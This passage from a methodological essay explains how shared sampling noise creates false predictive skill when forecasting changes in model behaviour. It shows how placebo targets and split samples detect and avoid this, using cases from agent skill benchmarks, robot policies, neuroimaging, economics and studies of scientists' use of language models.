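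A developer trains a classifier to predict the shifts on 500 prompts, then tests it on shifts measured from new answers to the same prompts. Is the result free of error?

The result is free of shared sampling noise, but the classifier may have memorised which prompts shift. Kapoor and Narayanan count testing on the same people or units used for training as leakage, unless the claim is about data with the same overlap. The result is therefore valid for those 500 prompts but not for new ones. Such overlap can raise accuracy considerably. Baygin and colleagues constructed a case with 20 brain recordings from each of 30 people, in which accuracy was 97.0% when recordings from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 71.0% when they could not.

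*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for systems that search for better prompts. Averaging over repeated answers estimates the expected score on a particular question, but performance after deployment also depends on questions the search never used.

**One run without help.** *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) is about whether a skill, a set of reusable instructions, will help an agent with its current task. Suppose a forecaster runs the agent once without the skill and uses the result to predict the skill's gain. The gain is then measured as the result with the skill minus the result of that same run without it. Which error is this?

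The paper's error fits at least three of these categories. The predictor and the gain share the noise of the unaided run. The observed scores also have a ceiling, since after a success the gain can only be 0 or −1. The error is also leakage under either definition, because the paper's task is to predict the gain before either outcome is known. Results from earlier attempts at the task would be legitimate predictors if they were available in practice and the forecaster measured the gain from new runs.

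Duan predicted one post-trained model's gains from another's, measuring both against the same baseline, on problems that the base model had solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts. It is unclear whether the result reflects anything besides shared noise.

The existing model's results are available before the new training run, so there is no leakage from the future. There is some regression to the mean, because a problem can qualify through bad luck in the base samples, and that bad luck then inflates the gains of both models. For one base model, Duan dealt with both this error and the shared noise by using 128 base samples to select the problems and two separate sets of 64 as the baselines. Duan also tried predicting post-training accuracy, which is measured without subtracting a baseline. The existing model still predicted better than a larger model's pass rate did. Its correlation was 0.08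 higher for one base model and 0.19 higher for the other.

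## Testing a predictor on a target with no true change

A developer who suspects shared noise can measure its effect by repeating the analysis on a placebo target, which has no true change but still contains the noise that the real target shares with the predictor. Because there is nothing real to predict, any consistent apparent skill must come from the shared noise or some other flaw in the analysis.

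In the running example, the developer could draw a second set of ten base samples for each prompt and treat them as if they came from the updated model. Call the new observed rate p̂′ = p + e′. The placebo shift is

p̂′ − p̂ = e′ − e.

The placebo shift's covariance with the observed base rate is −Var(e), the same as the noise covariance for the real shift. With the true rates assumed earlier, the placebo correlation averages −0.41. If the correlation on the real target is also about −0.41, it provides no evidence that the base rate predicts anything about the update.

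### The procedure

The same steps work for any predictor, from a single pass rate to a trained classifier.

1. List every sample that enters both the predictor and the target, including samples that enter through a feature such as answer length.
2. Build a target with a true shift of zero, calculated in the same way as the real one, and let it share samples with the predictor in the same places.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline on this target, including any screening of features, fitting, tuning and cross-validation.
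4. Repeat with new random draws to get a distribution of placebo results.
5. Compare the skill on the real target with that distribution.

Refitting matters because a fitted predictor adapts to its target. Suppose the update did nothing in the earlier case of 1,000 useless features and 100 prompts, where the best feature has a correlation of about 0.34 with the observed shift. If the developer screens the features again on each placebo target, the best one will again reach about 0.34, which shows that screening can produce this correlation without any true change. The feature chosen on the real target would have a correlation only about half as large with the placebo shift, so keeping it would make it seem to have real skill. A predictor fixed before the developer saw any data needs no refitting.

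The placebo test needs repeating because chance affects each result. With a thousand prompts, the placebo correlations in the running example will usually fall within 0.05 of −0.41. If k of B placebo runs show at least as much skill as the real analysis, the usual p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so the smallest possible p-value from 60 runs is about 0.016.

The real result can be higher or lower than the placebo result. In the earlier examples, the observed correlation was −0.58 when the update moved the true rates towards 0.5 and −0.22 when it moved them away. Both correlations are well outside the placebo range, so both are evidence of a true relation, even though −0.22 is closer to zero than the placebo result.

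Gong, Beckmann and Smith (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Individualised prediction of longitudinal change in multimodal brain imaging*. They tried to predict changes in people's brain scans over about two years from the first scan alone. Because the first scan and the change share noise, a model can appear to do this by predicting the first scan with its sign reversed. For one brain network, they estimated that noise alone would give a correlation of about −0.49 between the first scan and the change. The actual correlation was −0.63, which they took as a sign that some real change may exist.

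### Sampling the unchanged model again

A second sample from the unchanged model is the most direct placebo, because the model itself produces the noise. In the running example, this requires ten more samples per prompt, which increases the developer's total by half.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used repeated samples to check a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. Forty combinations of model and settings each answered the same questions twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

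Kaplan checked a difference between averages, but the same data could be used to test a predictor. The first sample would provide the predictor and the baseline, and the second would serve as the updated model's results.

The second sample should come from the same conditions as the samples it replaces. When Kaplan ran the unmodified model on different server instances, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. If the developer measures the updated model on a new server, a placebo sample from the old server will leave out that variation. The robot study, *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, also found unexplained variation between rounds. Across eleven rounds of the same 324 test episodes with identical code, the success rates spanned 14.5 points, compared with about 9 expected from independent sampling.

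Fine-tuning on harmless data may itself change a model's behaviour, so a model fine-tuned this way is a useful control but not a placebo in this sense. Kaplan's unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, and a version fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 79%. That difference was within the noise, but other researchers have found that harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

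This construction also suits Duan's problem of predicting one post-trained model's gains from another's. The target would be the difference between two sets of samples from the base model, and one of those sets would also be the baseline for the existing model's gains. For one base model, Duan drew 64 extra samples per problem for a separate baseline, and these could have been the second set.

### Exchanging labels within each item

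If the old model is no longer available, the developer can build a placebo from the existing samples. For each prompt, the developer pools the ten base samples and ten updated samples, then splits them at random into "before" and "after" groups of ten. If the update had no effect, the original labels were arbitrary, so the shuffled data have the same distribution as the real data.

Suppose a prompt showed the behaviour in three of ten base samples and five of ten updated samples, so the pool contains eight successes in twenty samples. Each deal puts four successes in the "before" group on average, so the placebo shift has a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is about 22 percentage points. When the "before" group gets six successes, the "after" group gets two, so a high base rate again goes with an apparent fall.

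The developer must recalculate both the shift and the predictor, using the new "before" group for the predictor. If the predictor keeps its original value while the target uses the exchanged samples, the two no longer share noise as they did before the exchange, and their correlation averages zero. The developer must also recalculate any other feature that comes from the samples, such as the share of unfinished answers. Features that don't depend on the samples, such as prompt length, can stay the same.

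Randomly exchanging samples between the two conditions assumes that the samples would be interchangeable if the update had no effect. Zhang and Long point out that a temporary server failure can violate this assumption by spoiling several trials in one condition. Random exchange would spread the spoiled trials over both conditions, although in the real data they are all in one.

A large true change also adds noise to the placebo. If a prompt has no successes before the update and ten out of ten afterwards, both rates may have almost no sampling noise. But half of the pooled samples are successes, so splitting them at random produces a lot of noise. Drawing a second sample from the old model avoids this, because the old model's success rate on that prompt is still close to zero.

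### Simulating an unchanged model

The developer can also simulate the placebo, using an estimate of the true rates and a model of the noise. For each prompt, the computer draws two sets of ten simulated answers with the same success probability. It uses the first set for the predictor, and the placebo shift is the second set's success rate minus the first set's. The simulation takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times.

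The placebo correlation depends on the success probabilities used in the simulation. Treating each prompt's observed base rate as its true rate would make the simulated prompts differ too much from one another and give them too little sampling noise. In the running example, the observed rates have a variance of 0.061, while the true rates' variance is 0.04. The placebo correlation would then be −0.34 instead of −0.41, and a base rate with no predictive value would seem to beat the placebo.

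Shrinking each observed rate towards the average has the opposite problem. The best linear estimates of the true rates have a variance of only about 0.026 across prompts, which gives a placebo correlation of −0.48. The developer should instead estimate the distribution of true rates, which here has a variance of 0.061 − 0.021 = 0.04, and draw the simulated rates from it. If the predictor also uses other features of the prompt, each simulated rate should come from the range of true rates plausible for that prompt, so that the features still match the rate.

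Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, used simulation to reinterpret a study of 47 gum-disease lesions. Deeper pockets in the gum had larger percentage reductions after surgery (correlation 0.354, p = 0.015 against a correlation of zero). Tu simulated treatment in which percentage reduction was unrelated to initial depth, while keeping the measured correlation between depths before and after surgery. The simulated correlation averaged 0.64, and 95% of the values fell between 0.406 and 0.778. The observed 0.354 was below this range, so the lesions with deeper pockets had in fact benefited less in percentage terms.

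Tu's simulation differs from a placebo target in that the lesions do improve, but the expected percentage improvement is the same at every initial depth. Another simulation, of immune-cell counts in 100 HIV patients, supported the original finding, because the observed correlation of 0.711 was above the upper end of the simulated range, 0.638. Tu also found that measurement error made false positives more common with the paper's proposed test, which assumes that the variation in each set of measurements, relative to its mean, is free of error.

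### Why shuffling across items fails

A shuffle test is misleading when the predictor and the observed shift share noise. Many researchers would start with this test, which keeps each prompt's predictor in place, shuffles the observed shifts among the prompts, and checks whether the skill disappears. The shuffle pairs one prompt's base rate with another prompt's shift. These come from different samples, so their noise has no covariance, and the correlation averages zero whether or not the original skill was real.

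In the running example with a thousand prompts, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The unshuffled correlation of −0.41 is about 13 standard deviations from zero, so the developer would conclude that the base rate has real skill even though the update did nothing. The test correctly shows that the base rate is related to the observed shift, but it can't show whether the relation comes from true changes, because shuffling breaks any link due to shared noise as well as any link due to true changes.

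Shuffling only the updated rates is no better. Suppose the developer keeps each prompt's base rate in both the predictor and the shift, but subtracts it from the updated rate of a randomly chosen prompt. This keeps the shared noise, but the true shift is no longer zero because the two rates belong to different prompts. A prompt with a true rate of 0.8 will usually seem to fall, and one with 0.2 will usually seem to rise. The correlation becomes −0.71, much more negative than the correct placebo value of −0.41. Tu similarly objects to an older null value for the correlation between a ratio and its denominator, because it assumed that measurements before and after treatment were uncorrelated.

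| Placebo in the running example | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Second sample from the base model | −0.41 |
| Exchange within each prompt, predictor recalculated | −0.41 |
| Exchange within each prompt, original predictor kept | 0 |
| Shifts shuffled across prompts | 0 |
| Updated rates shuffled across prompts | −0.71 |

The hypothesis a shuffle tests depends on what the shuffle leaves in place. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) compares two tests that differ in this way. The first permutes the class labels to test whether a classifier has found real class structure. The second permutes the features within each class to test whether the classifier uses dependencies between features.

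One kind of shuffle can detect a flaw that another misses. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) studied classifiers that diagnose disease from repeated recordings of the same people. If the same people appear in the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise the person instead of the disease.

To detect this, they shuffle the diagnoses among people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label, and retrain the classifier after every shuffle. The new labels contain no information about disease, but a classifier can still score well by recognising people, so its AUC stays above 0.5. Shuffling labels separately for each recording would also break the link between person and label, and the AUC would fall to about 0.5 whether or not the original classifier had this flaw.

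The same distinction comes up in checks of Bayesian computation. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) describes a test in which a classifier's examples come in batches and are not independent of one another. Permuting the labels within each batch gives a valid test, but permuting them across all batches does not, because the p-values are then not uniform when the null hypothesis is true.

### Rules for skipping skill packages

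Zhang and Long applied within-item exchange to SkillsBench, a benchmark of coding agents that can load skills, which are packages of instructions, reference material and scripts for a type of task. Skills help on average but sometimes seem to do harm, so developers have proposed rules for skipping them when an agent already does well without them.

Zhang and Long reanalysed 8,769 trials on 83 tasks. The trials fall into 1,531 cells. Each cell pairs one task with one configuration of model and agent software, run with and without the package. Each cell has at most three trials per condition, and almost all scores are 0 or 1. The average score rose from 26.5% without the packages to 44.1% with them, but scores fell in 206 cells.

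The simplest rule skips the package if the agent's average score without it is at least 0.8. With three pass/fail trials, all three must pass. Zhang and Long also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 17 features: the score without the package, an indicator for one kind of agent software, and 15 descriptors of the package and the prompt. One version loads the package if the predicted gain is more than 0.02. A more cautious version requires a predicted gain above zero and a predicted probability of loss below 25%. A third forest uses only the score without the package and the software indicator.

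They first evaluated these rules by replay, the usual method. Replay gives a rule the average score of the trials with the package if the rule loads it, and of the trials without the package if the rule skips it. For the placebo, they exchanged the condition labels at random within each cell, retrained the forests and replayed the rules. Finally, they set aside one trial per condition in each of the 1,448 cells that had enough trials, let the rules decide from the remaining trials, and scored the decisions on the trials they had set aside.

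The table gives each rule's gain over always loading the package, in percentage points.

| Rule | Replay | Labels exchanged | Held-out trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip if baseline is at least 0.8 | +2.65 | +3.5 | +0.02 (−0.85 to +0.90) |
| Forest, predicted gain | +2.79 | +6.1 | −0.13 (−1.04 to +0.79) |
| Forest, cautious | +1.72 | +5.5 | −0.89 (−1.98 to +0.22) |
| Forest, baseline and software only | +0.67 | +5.3 | −1.43 (−2.68 to −0.17) |
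| Condition with the higher observed score | +5.46 | +9.5 | −1.65 (−2.99 to −0.29) |

The simple rule and the two full forests appeared to gain 1.7 to 2.8 points in replay. They appeared to gain 3.5 to 6.1 points after the exchange, when skipping a package could make no true difference. On held-out trials, no rule had a significant gain, and the last two rules in the table made the agents significantly worse.

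The placebo gains are probably larger than the replay gains partly because the packages help. A rule that skips a useful package gives up a true gain, which offsets some of the false gain, but after the exchange there is no true gain to lose. This is one reason a developer cannot correct the real result by subtracting the placebo result from it.

Zhang and Long use a single cell to explain the false gain. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.7 with or without the package. It will pass all three unaided trials with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. In that case the rule skips the package and replay records a score of 1.0, although the agent would pass only 70% of new trials. The rule appears to gain 0.3 in about 34% of repetitions and nothing in the rest, so the average false gain is

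0.343 × (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.103,

or about 10 percentage points. With ten trials per condition, the false gain would still be about 5.6 points. A new trial removes it completely, because the agent passes with probability 0.7 whichever option the rule chose.

The held-out trials show the same effect in the real data. In cells with a baseline of at least 0.8 on the trials used for decisions, loading the package appeared to lower the score by 20.8 points on those trials, but it lowered the score by only 0.1 points on the held-out trials, with an interval from a loss of 4.9 to a gain of 4.7.

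Some packages may still do harm. The cells that showed a loss on the decision trials lost an average of 55.6 points on those trials and 6.9 points on the held-out trials (interval 0.7 to 12.9). Zhang and Long also tested each task separately using within-cell exchange. Thirty tasks had significant gains and none had a significant loss, but with so few trials the tests could reliably detect only losses of more than about 24 to 30 points.

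### What an AUC of 0.884 was measuring

One of Zhang and Long's forests had an AUC of 0.884 for predicting which cells would show a loss, mostly because of a floor effect. In 921 of the 1,531 cells (60%), the agent failed every unaided trial, so its observed score could not fall.

A predictor that checks only whether the baseline is above zero has an AUC of 0.848. All 206 cells with losses have a baseline above zero, and so do 404 of the 1,325 cells without losses. In about 69.5% of pairs of one cell with a loss and one without, the cell without a loss has a zero baseline, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. The other 30.5% of pairs are ties, so the AUC is 0.695 + 0.305/2, or about 0.848.

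Among the 610 cells where a loss was possible, the forest's AUC was only 0.62. Even that partly reflected which tasks the cells came from. All cells with the same task have the same 15 descriptors, so a forest trained on some of them can learn whether that task tends to show losses. When Zhang and Long kept all of a task's cells in the same cross-validation fold, the AUC fell to 0.55.

In the placebo test, the forest still had an AUC of 0.858 across all cells after the labels were exchanged. When it predicted whether the score would fall on held-out trials, its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for checking whether the baseline on the other trials was above zero. Some of this skill is real, because the score of an agent that rarely succeeds at a task can't fall much, but the package descriptors added very little.

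Zhang and Long chose the cutoffs and the forest settings after an analysis of all the trials, including those they later held out. They therefore treat the held-out results as a retrospective check, and do not rule out that a rule based on separate test runs could be effective. The results do show that the replay gains were not reliable evidence for these rules.

### Rerunning an unchanged robot policy

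*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* used a second sample from the unchanged model to test a robotics intervention. The researchers ran a robot-control model on four simulated tasks, with and without a system that briefly takes over when the robot seems stuck. A common measure of the benefit is the rescue rate, the share of failed episodes that succeed when repeated with the intervention.

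The placebo was a rerun of the same episode without the intervention. On a task in which the robot hits a block with a hammer, the intervention rescued 63.5% of failures, but rerunning the unchanged model rescued 43.2%. About two thirds of the apparent rescues therefore needed only another attempt.

The rescue rate counts only episodes that failed the first time, so regression to the mean inflates it. Selecting episodes that succeeded the first time instead makes the second run look worse. On the hammer task, 36.8% of successes turned into failures when the unchanged model ran again, compared with 29.1% with the intervention.

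These two effects balance when nothing has changed. The model succeeded in 54% of its first runs, so the placebo rescued 0.46 × 43.2%, or about 19.9%, of all episodes and spoiled 0.54 × 36.8%, also about 19.9%. The intervention rescued 29.2% of all episodes and spoiled 15.7%, a net gain of 13.5 percentage points. Comparing with the placebo does not change this net gain, but it reveals how misleading the rescue rate is on its own.

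The researchers detected no net gain from the intervention on the other three tasks. In one, where the robot rotates an object with a QR code, the intervention rescued 40.7% of failures, while the placebo, rerunning the unchanged model, rescued 43.3%. Without the placebo, the intervention would have looked useful.

Unlike the intervention, the rerun repeats the whole episode from the start. The researchers note that a robot able to detect its own failures and reset the scene could use such retries. They calculate that one retry after each failure on the hammer task would raise the success rate by about 19.9 points, more than the 13.5 points gained from the intervention.

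## What a placebo result does and does not show

Skill on a placebo target counts against the real analysis only if three premises hold:

1. The placebo has no true effect.
2. It keeps the flaw suspected in the real analysis.
3. It adds no flaw of its own.

If all three are true, skill on the placebo indicates false skill in the real analysis. The size of the placebo skill measures the amount of false skill only if the flaw is also equally large in both analyses.

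Most of the theory comes from research on cause and effect. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, describe a placebo test as a check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold. The test "fails" if it finds the association and "passes" otherwise. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same reasoning to predictive models. If a model predicts an outcome it is not supposed to measure just as well as the intended one, that is evidence against the claim that it measures the intended outcome.

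### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Chance can make a sound analysis fail a placebo test or a flawed one pass. Suppose a sound analysis fails with probability p₀ and a flawed one with probability p₁ (the power of the test). By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds of a flaw by p₁/p₀, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). Eggers and colleagues point out that the result is informative only if p₁ is greater than p₀.

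In the running example, shared noise gives a placebo correlation of −0.41 on average. Suppose the developer tests whether the placebo correlation differs from zero, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 100 prompts, the test detects the flaw about 99% of the time, so a pass cuts the odds of a flaw by a factor of about a hundred. With 20 prompts, it detects the flaw only about 44% of the time. If the developer initially gave the flaw a 50% probability, a pass with 20 prompts should lower that only to 37%.

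Weak placebo tests are a practical problem in economics. Economists often compare how two groups change after only one receives a treatment, and use the period before the treatment as a placebo. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reports simulations based on papers in three leading journals. In these simulations, flaws that the usual placebo test would detect only half the time often produced a bias at least as large as the estimated effect.

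### Does the placebo have no true effect?

A dispute about scientists' use of language models depends on this premise. A 2025 paper in *Science* reported that researchers posted more preprints after they started using the models. It took each researcher's start date to be the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as machine-assisted.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that this date depends on how much a researcher posts. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the probability of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

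1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which rises with n. The comparison month, just before the first flag, has no flagged papers and so tends to be a month of low output. Later months are ordinary, which makes output appear to rise. If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, the false rise is −log(1 − p) on a log scale. For p = 0.2 this is 0.22, or an apparent increase of 25%.

Renault and colleagues kept the dating rule but replaced the detector with flags that contain no information about language models. Their replication of the original analysis gave an average rise of 0.36. Flagging papers at random gave 0.30, and flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37. In another placebo, they ran the detector on papers from before ChatGPT and found a rise of 0.11. They claim only that this pattern is not distinctive evidence of an effect from language models, not that there is no effect.

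The original team argues in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that the random and keyword placebos contain part of the real effect. If language models raised output, many researchers would have had a surge of papers when they started using them. Any flag that is more likely in busy months, even a random one, would tend to land on that surge. In the team's data, real adopters were over-represented by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 among the researchers the placebo flags selected, including within groups that had posted similar numbers of papers before ChatGPT.

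This overlap shows that the placebos could contain a real effect, but not that they did. People with high output after ChatGPT's release, whatever the reason, are more likely to get either kind of flag, so some overlap would occur even if language models had no effect. The random placebos also gave larger rises than the Poisson formula predicts. At flag rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the rises were 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, compared with predictions of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36. A real effect in the placebo could explain the excess, but so could output that varies more from month to month than a Poisson distribution predicts.

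Kusumegi and colleagues have stronger evidence from a placebo that flagged papers at random at the detector's rate of 14.7%. They matched the rate because the false rise depends on it. The rise was 0.119 larger with the real detector than with the random flags (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169). With a stricter detector that flagged 5.4% of papers, the difference was 0.183. If the random flags also pick up some of the real effect, these differences underestimate it.

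The match could also err in the other direction. If the detector flags some people's writing much more often than others', adopters will mostly be people with high flag rates, and their false rise will be larger than the average rate implies. However, Kusumegi and colleagues found about the same output spike in the adoption month with the detector and the matched placebo, which suggests that the match was fairly good.

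Kusumegi and colleagues also tried designs that avoid the faulty comparison month. Researchers flagged in 2023 posted 17.3% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The same calculation on data from before ChatGPT gave a change of −0.9%. They conclude that the timing artefact is "real but bounded", and do not claim that language models caused the remaining increase.

The pre-ChatGPT placebo cannot contain an effect of ChatGPT, but the detector flagged fewer papers in that period, so the false rise was smaller than in the real analysis. A developer choosing a placebo can face a similar tradeoff. A second sample from a hosted model may contain a true shift if the provider has updated the model since the first sample, while old stored samples may lack noise from the current server.

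### Does it keep the suspected flaw?

A placebo result of zero means little if no other result was possible. Opoku and Banahene (2026) include such a placebo in *CleanScore* and state its limits clearly. They check for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training by comparing its accuracy on each public question with its accuracy on two new rewrites. A model may do better on the public version because it memorised the question or because the rewrites are harder.

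In one check, they take a private question with several versions and label one of them the "original" at random. Suppose there are three versions, with scores a, b and c. The average advantage over the three possible labels is

⅓[(a − (b + c)/2) + (b − (a + c)/2) + (c − (a + b)/2)] = 0.

Each score is added once and subtracted twice at half weight, so the check returns zero for any scores, as it did for every model in the audit. It can catch a programming error or a mix-up between versions, but it cannot detect a systematic difference between an original and its rewrites, because random labels remove that difference. Shuffling shifts across prompts fails as a placebo for the same reason.

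Opoku and Banahene test whether rewriting makes questions harder by using another placebo, a set of 100 questions that they wrote and never published. Each question has a first version in the style of the benchmark and two rewrites, and they always treat the first version as the original. No model can have memorised these questions, so any systematic advantage for the first version comes from the rewriting.

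This placebo keeps the flaw but measures it imprecisely. On its 40 science questions, one small model scored 8.8 percentage points lower on the first versions than on the rewrites, with a margin of error of 11 points. On the public benchmark questions, the same model scored 1.5 points higher on the originals than on the rewrites. If the researchers had treated the −8.8 as exact and subtracted it from the 1.5, they would have found an advantage of about 10 points, with a range of 5 to 15, and reported signs of memorisation. When they included the placebo's uncertainty, the range contained zero.

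### Does it add a flaw of its own?

Eggers and colleagues discuss a claim that shark attacks in New Jersey cost Woodrow Wilson votes in beach counties in 1916. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.01. Other researchers repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year with no shark attacks, and found a statistically significant effect in 27% of them instead of the expected 5%. This casts doubt on the original result only if the placebo elections resemble New Jersey in 1916. If coastal and inland counties diverged politically more often in later decades, the placebo tests have a flaw that the original analysis lacked.

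*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) shows how to trace an unexpected placebo result to its cause. Truong trained small neural networks on an arithmetic task and saved copies, called checkpoints, at different stages. Truong then briefly disturbed the training from each checkpoint and measured how the network's error responded. The aim was to find checkpoints from separate training runs that would respond alike.

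The baseline method matched checkpoints on three ordinary measures: the size of the network's weights, its training loss and its test loss. Adding 15 measures of the network's internals reduced the difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1%. To make the placebo, Truong split each internal measure into a part predictable from the ordinary measures and a remainder, then kept the predictable part but swapped the remainders between training runs, which broke their link to the response.

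The median gain across 100 placebos was 12.9%, and 30% of them did at least as well as the real measures. To learn why the placebo gain was not close to zero, Truong ran a separate comparison of three sets of 15 measures, each with its own placebo.

| Set of measures | Median placebo gain |
|---|---|
| Real internal measures | 11.0% |
| Synthetic, with the same relation to the ordinary measures but random remainders | 11.4% |
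| Pure noise | 3.1% |

Most of the placebo gain therefore comes from the relation between the internal and ordinary measures. Truong suggests that extra measures correlated with the baseline help the matching model fit patterns already in the baseline. The real internal measures have the same relation to the baseline, so the placebo reproduced a flaw in the real analysis.

The synthetic measures' remainders are already random, so exchanging them should not change the gain on average. But the gain was 5.1% before the exchange, compared with a median of 11.4% afterwards. This difference may be chance, since placebo gains vary widely, or the exchange may inflate the gain. Repeating the comparison with many synthetic sets would distinguish the two explanations.

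### A placebo that measures selection bias

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, used placebos to measure a bias in computer models of the fly brain. Researchers build these models from maps of real neural wiring and test whether they outperform models with shuffled wiring. The maps do not show properties such as how easily each cell fires, so modellers often tune these properties until the real wiring performs well. They then use the same values for the shuffled wiring, and this tends to favour the real wiring.

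For the placebo, Liu labelled one shuffled network "real" and compared it with others shuffled in the same way. Suppose the two networks' scores are normally distributed across settings, with the same mean, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ. If the modeller keeps only settings on which the "real" network scores above a threshold, its average false advantage is

σ(1 − ρ)λ,

where λ is the mean of a standard normal variable above the corresponding threshold. The advantage grows as the threshold becomes stricter. Liu used a more general version of this formula to predict the bias for six types of shuffling. For one type, the predicted bias was 0.022 and the measured bias 0.016. For the type with the largest bias, where only 10% of settings passed, the prediction was 0.147 and the measurement 0.184. All six predictions were within 40%.

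### What a researcher may write

If placebo skill is near zero, the researcher may write that the analysis showed little false skill from the sources the placebo kept, and should give an interval for how much it could have missed. Writing only that "the placebo effect was not significant" is too weak, because a small or noisy test would often give that result even if false skill were present. The researcher could instead use an equivalence test, which assumes a flaw until the data show that any bias is smaller than a stated limit. Eggers and colleagues note that this test does not make an imprecise placebo informative.

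A placebo check is more convincing if it can be shown to detect the flaw when the flaw is present. Provenzano showed this for the online experiments by setting every true effect to zero. When the same customers supplied both the decision and the payoff, all 69 candidate metrics appeared useful, with a median gain of 0.83 standard errors. With separate customers, the median gain was 0.0008 standard errors.

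Researchers should report the real result whether or not the data pass the placebo test. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated treatments with no effect, in groups that were already on different trends. The datasets that passed the placebo test tended to be those in which noise hid the difference in trends, and that noise also biased the estimated effect. Selecting only the datasets that passed increased the false positive rate.

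If the placebo shows as much skill as the real predictor, the result provides no evidence of skill beyond what the analysis produces without a true effect, but the predictor may still have some. In the running example, suppose the update shifted the true rates by amounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and these shifts had a true correlation of about −0.1 with the base rate. The observed correlation would still be about −0.41, the same as the placebo's, because the shifts also add variance to the target, which offsets the effect of their correlation with the base rate.

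A positive control, a test with a known signal, can show how much real skill the comparison could have missed. Truong added artificial signals to the internal measures and found that the analysis could distinguish them from the placebo at a strength of 0.71. The signal measured in the real data was 0.09 on the same scale. The analysis would have detected a strong signal of this kind, but could easily have missed one as weak as 0.09.

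Positive controls can also reveal effects that an analysis cannot detect at any sample size. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on benchmark questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewrites not used in training. An audit that compares these two gains would detect only the 6-point difference.

**Placebo skill between zero and the real skill.** If the real result exceeds nearly all the placebo results, the researcher can say that the suspected flaw does not fully explain it. Exceeding the median placebo result is not enough, since Truong's real gain did so and 30% of placebos still matched it. Subtracting the placebo result gives the true effect only if the bias is the same size in both analyses, which Eggers and colleagues call a strong assumption.

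Subtracting the placebo bias from a measured advantage is risky, as one of Liu's comparisons shows. The real wiring of a circuit that tracks the fly's heading had an advantage of 0.42 over shuffled wiring, and the placebo bias was 0.18. Subtraction would leave 0.24, but when Liu tuned each wiring separately, the advantage was only 0.13. The two figures measure slightly different things, since separate tuning compares each wiring at its best.

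A small placebo result also does not rule out flaws that the placebo was not designed to detect. In a model of the fly's learning circuit, the real wiring had an advantage of 0.09, about six times the placebo bias. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with independent measurements of the fly, the shuffled wiring had an advantage of 0.09 instead.

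## Measuring predictor and target on separate samples

A placebo target measures the false skill that shared samples produce, and separate samples prevent it. In the running example, the developer could divide each prompt's ten base samples at random into two blocks of five, with observed rates p + e_A and p + e_B. The predictor is the rate in block A, and the target is the updated rate minus the rate in block B. The noise covariance is then

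Cov(e_A, f − e_B) = Cov(e_A, f) − Cov(e_A, e_B) = 0,

because the samples are independent, so bad luck in block A makes bad luck in block B neither more nor less likely. This is true for any number of samples and any distribution of true rates.

In the earlier example, an update moved each rate away from 0.5 by a quarter of its distance from 0.5. The true correlation was +1, but measuring predictor and target on the same ten samples gave −0.22. Splitting those samples into two blocks of five, one for the predictor and one for the target, would give +0.14. This has the right sign but is weaker than the +0.20 that two separate sets of ten would give, because smaller blocks are noisier.

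### The procedure

1. Divide each item's baseline samples at random into two blocks.
2. Use only the first block to select items, compute predictors, fit models and choose cutoffs.
3. Subtract the second block's rate from the updated rate to get the target, and score the predictor against it.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling items, keeping all of an item's samples together.

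A fitted predictor learns from example shifts, and these must not share samples with its inputs either. In the example above, a regression trained on shared samples would learn that common behaviours become rarer. Its forecasts would then have a correlation of about −0.14 with the separately measured shifts, which is worse than no forecast. To avoid this, the developer can divide the first block again, using one part for the inputs and the other for the training shifts. The developer also needs to divide the updated model's samples, unless the predictor is trained on some prompts and scored on others.

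Averaging over many divisions removes the chance variation from choosing any single one, but it does not raise the expected correlation from +0.14 to +0.20. The divisions also reuse the same samples, so the spread of their results is not a confidence interval. Blocks of about equal size are close to the best choice in this example.

### When two blocks are not enough

Some targets need more than two blocks. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how putting meaningless text in front of benchmark questions changed the rate of correct answers, p. They drew 20 answers per question without the text and 20 with it, then tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question, p(1 − p), predicts the squared change in p. For GPT-5.4, the correlation across 1,690 questions was 0.66 when the uncertainty and the change were computed from the same answers.

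Measuring the uncertainty on separate answers would not have removed the spurious predictive skill, because uncertainty would still predict the squared noise. If the text had no effect, the expected squared difference between two sets of 20 answers would be 2p(1 − p)/20, which is one tenth of the uncertainty, p(1 − p).

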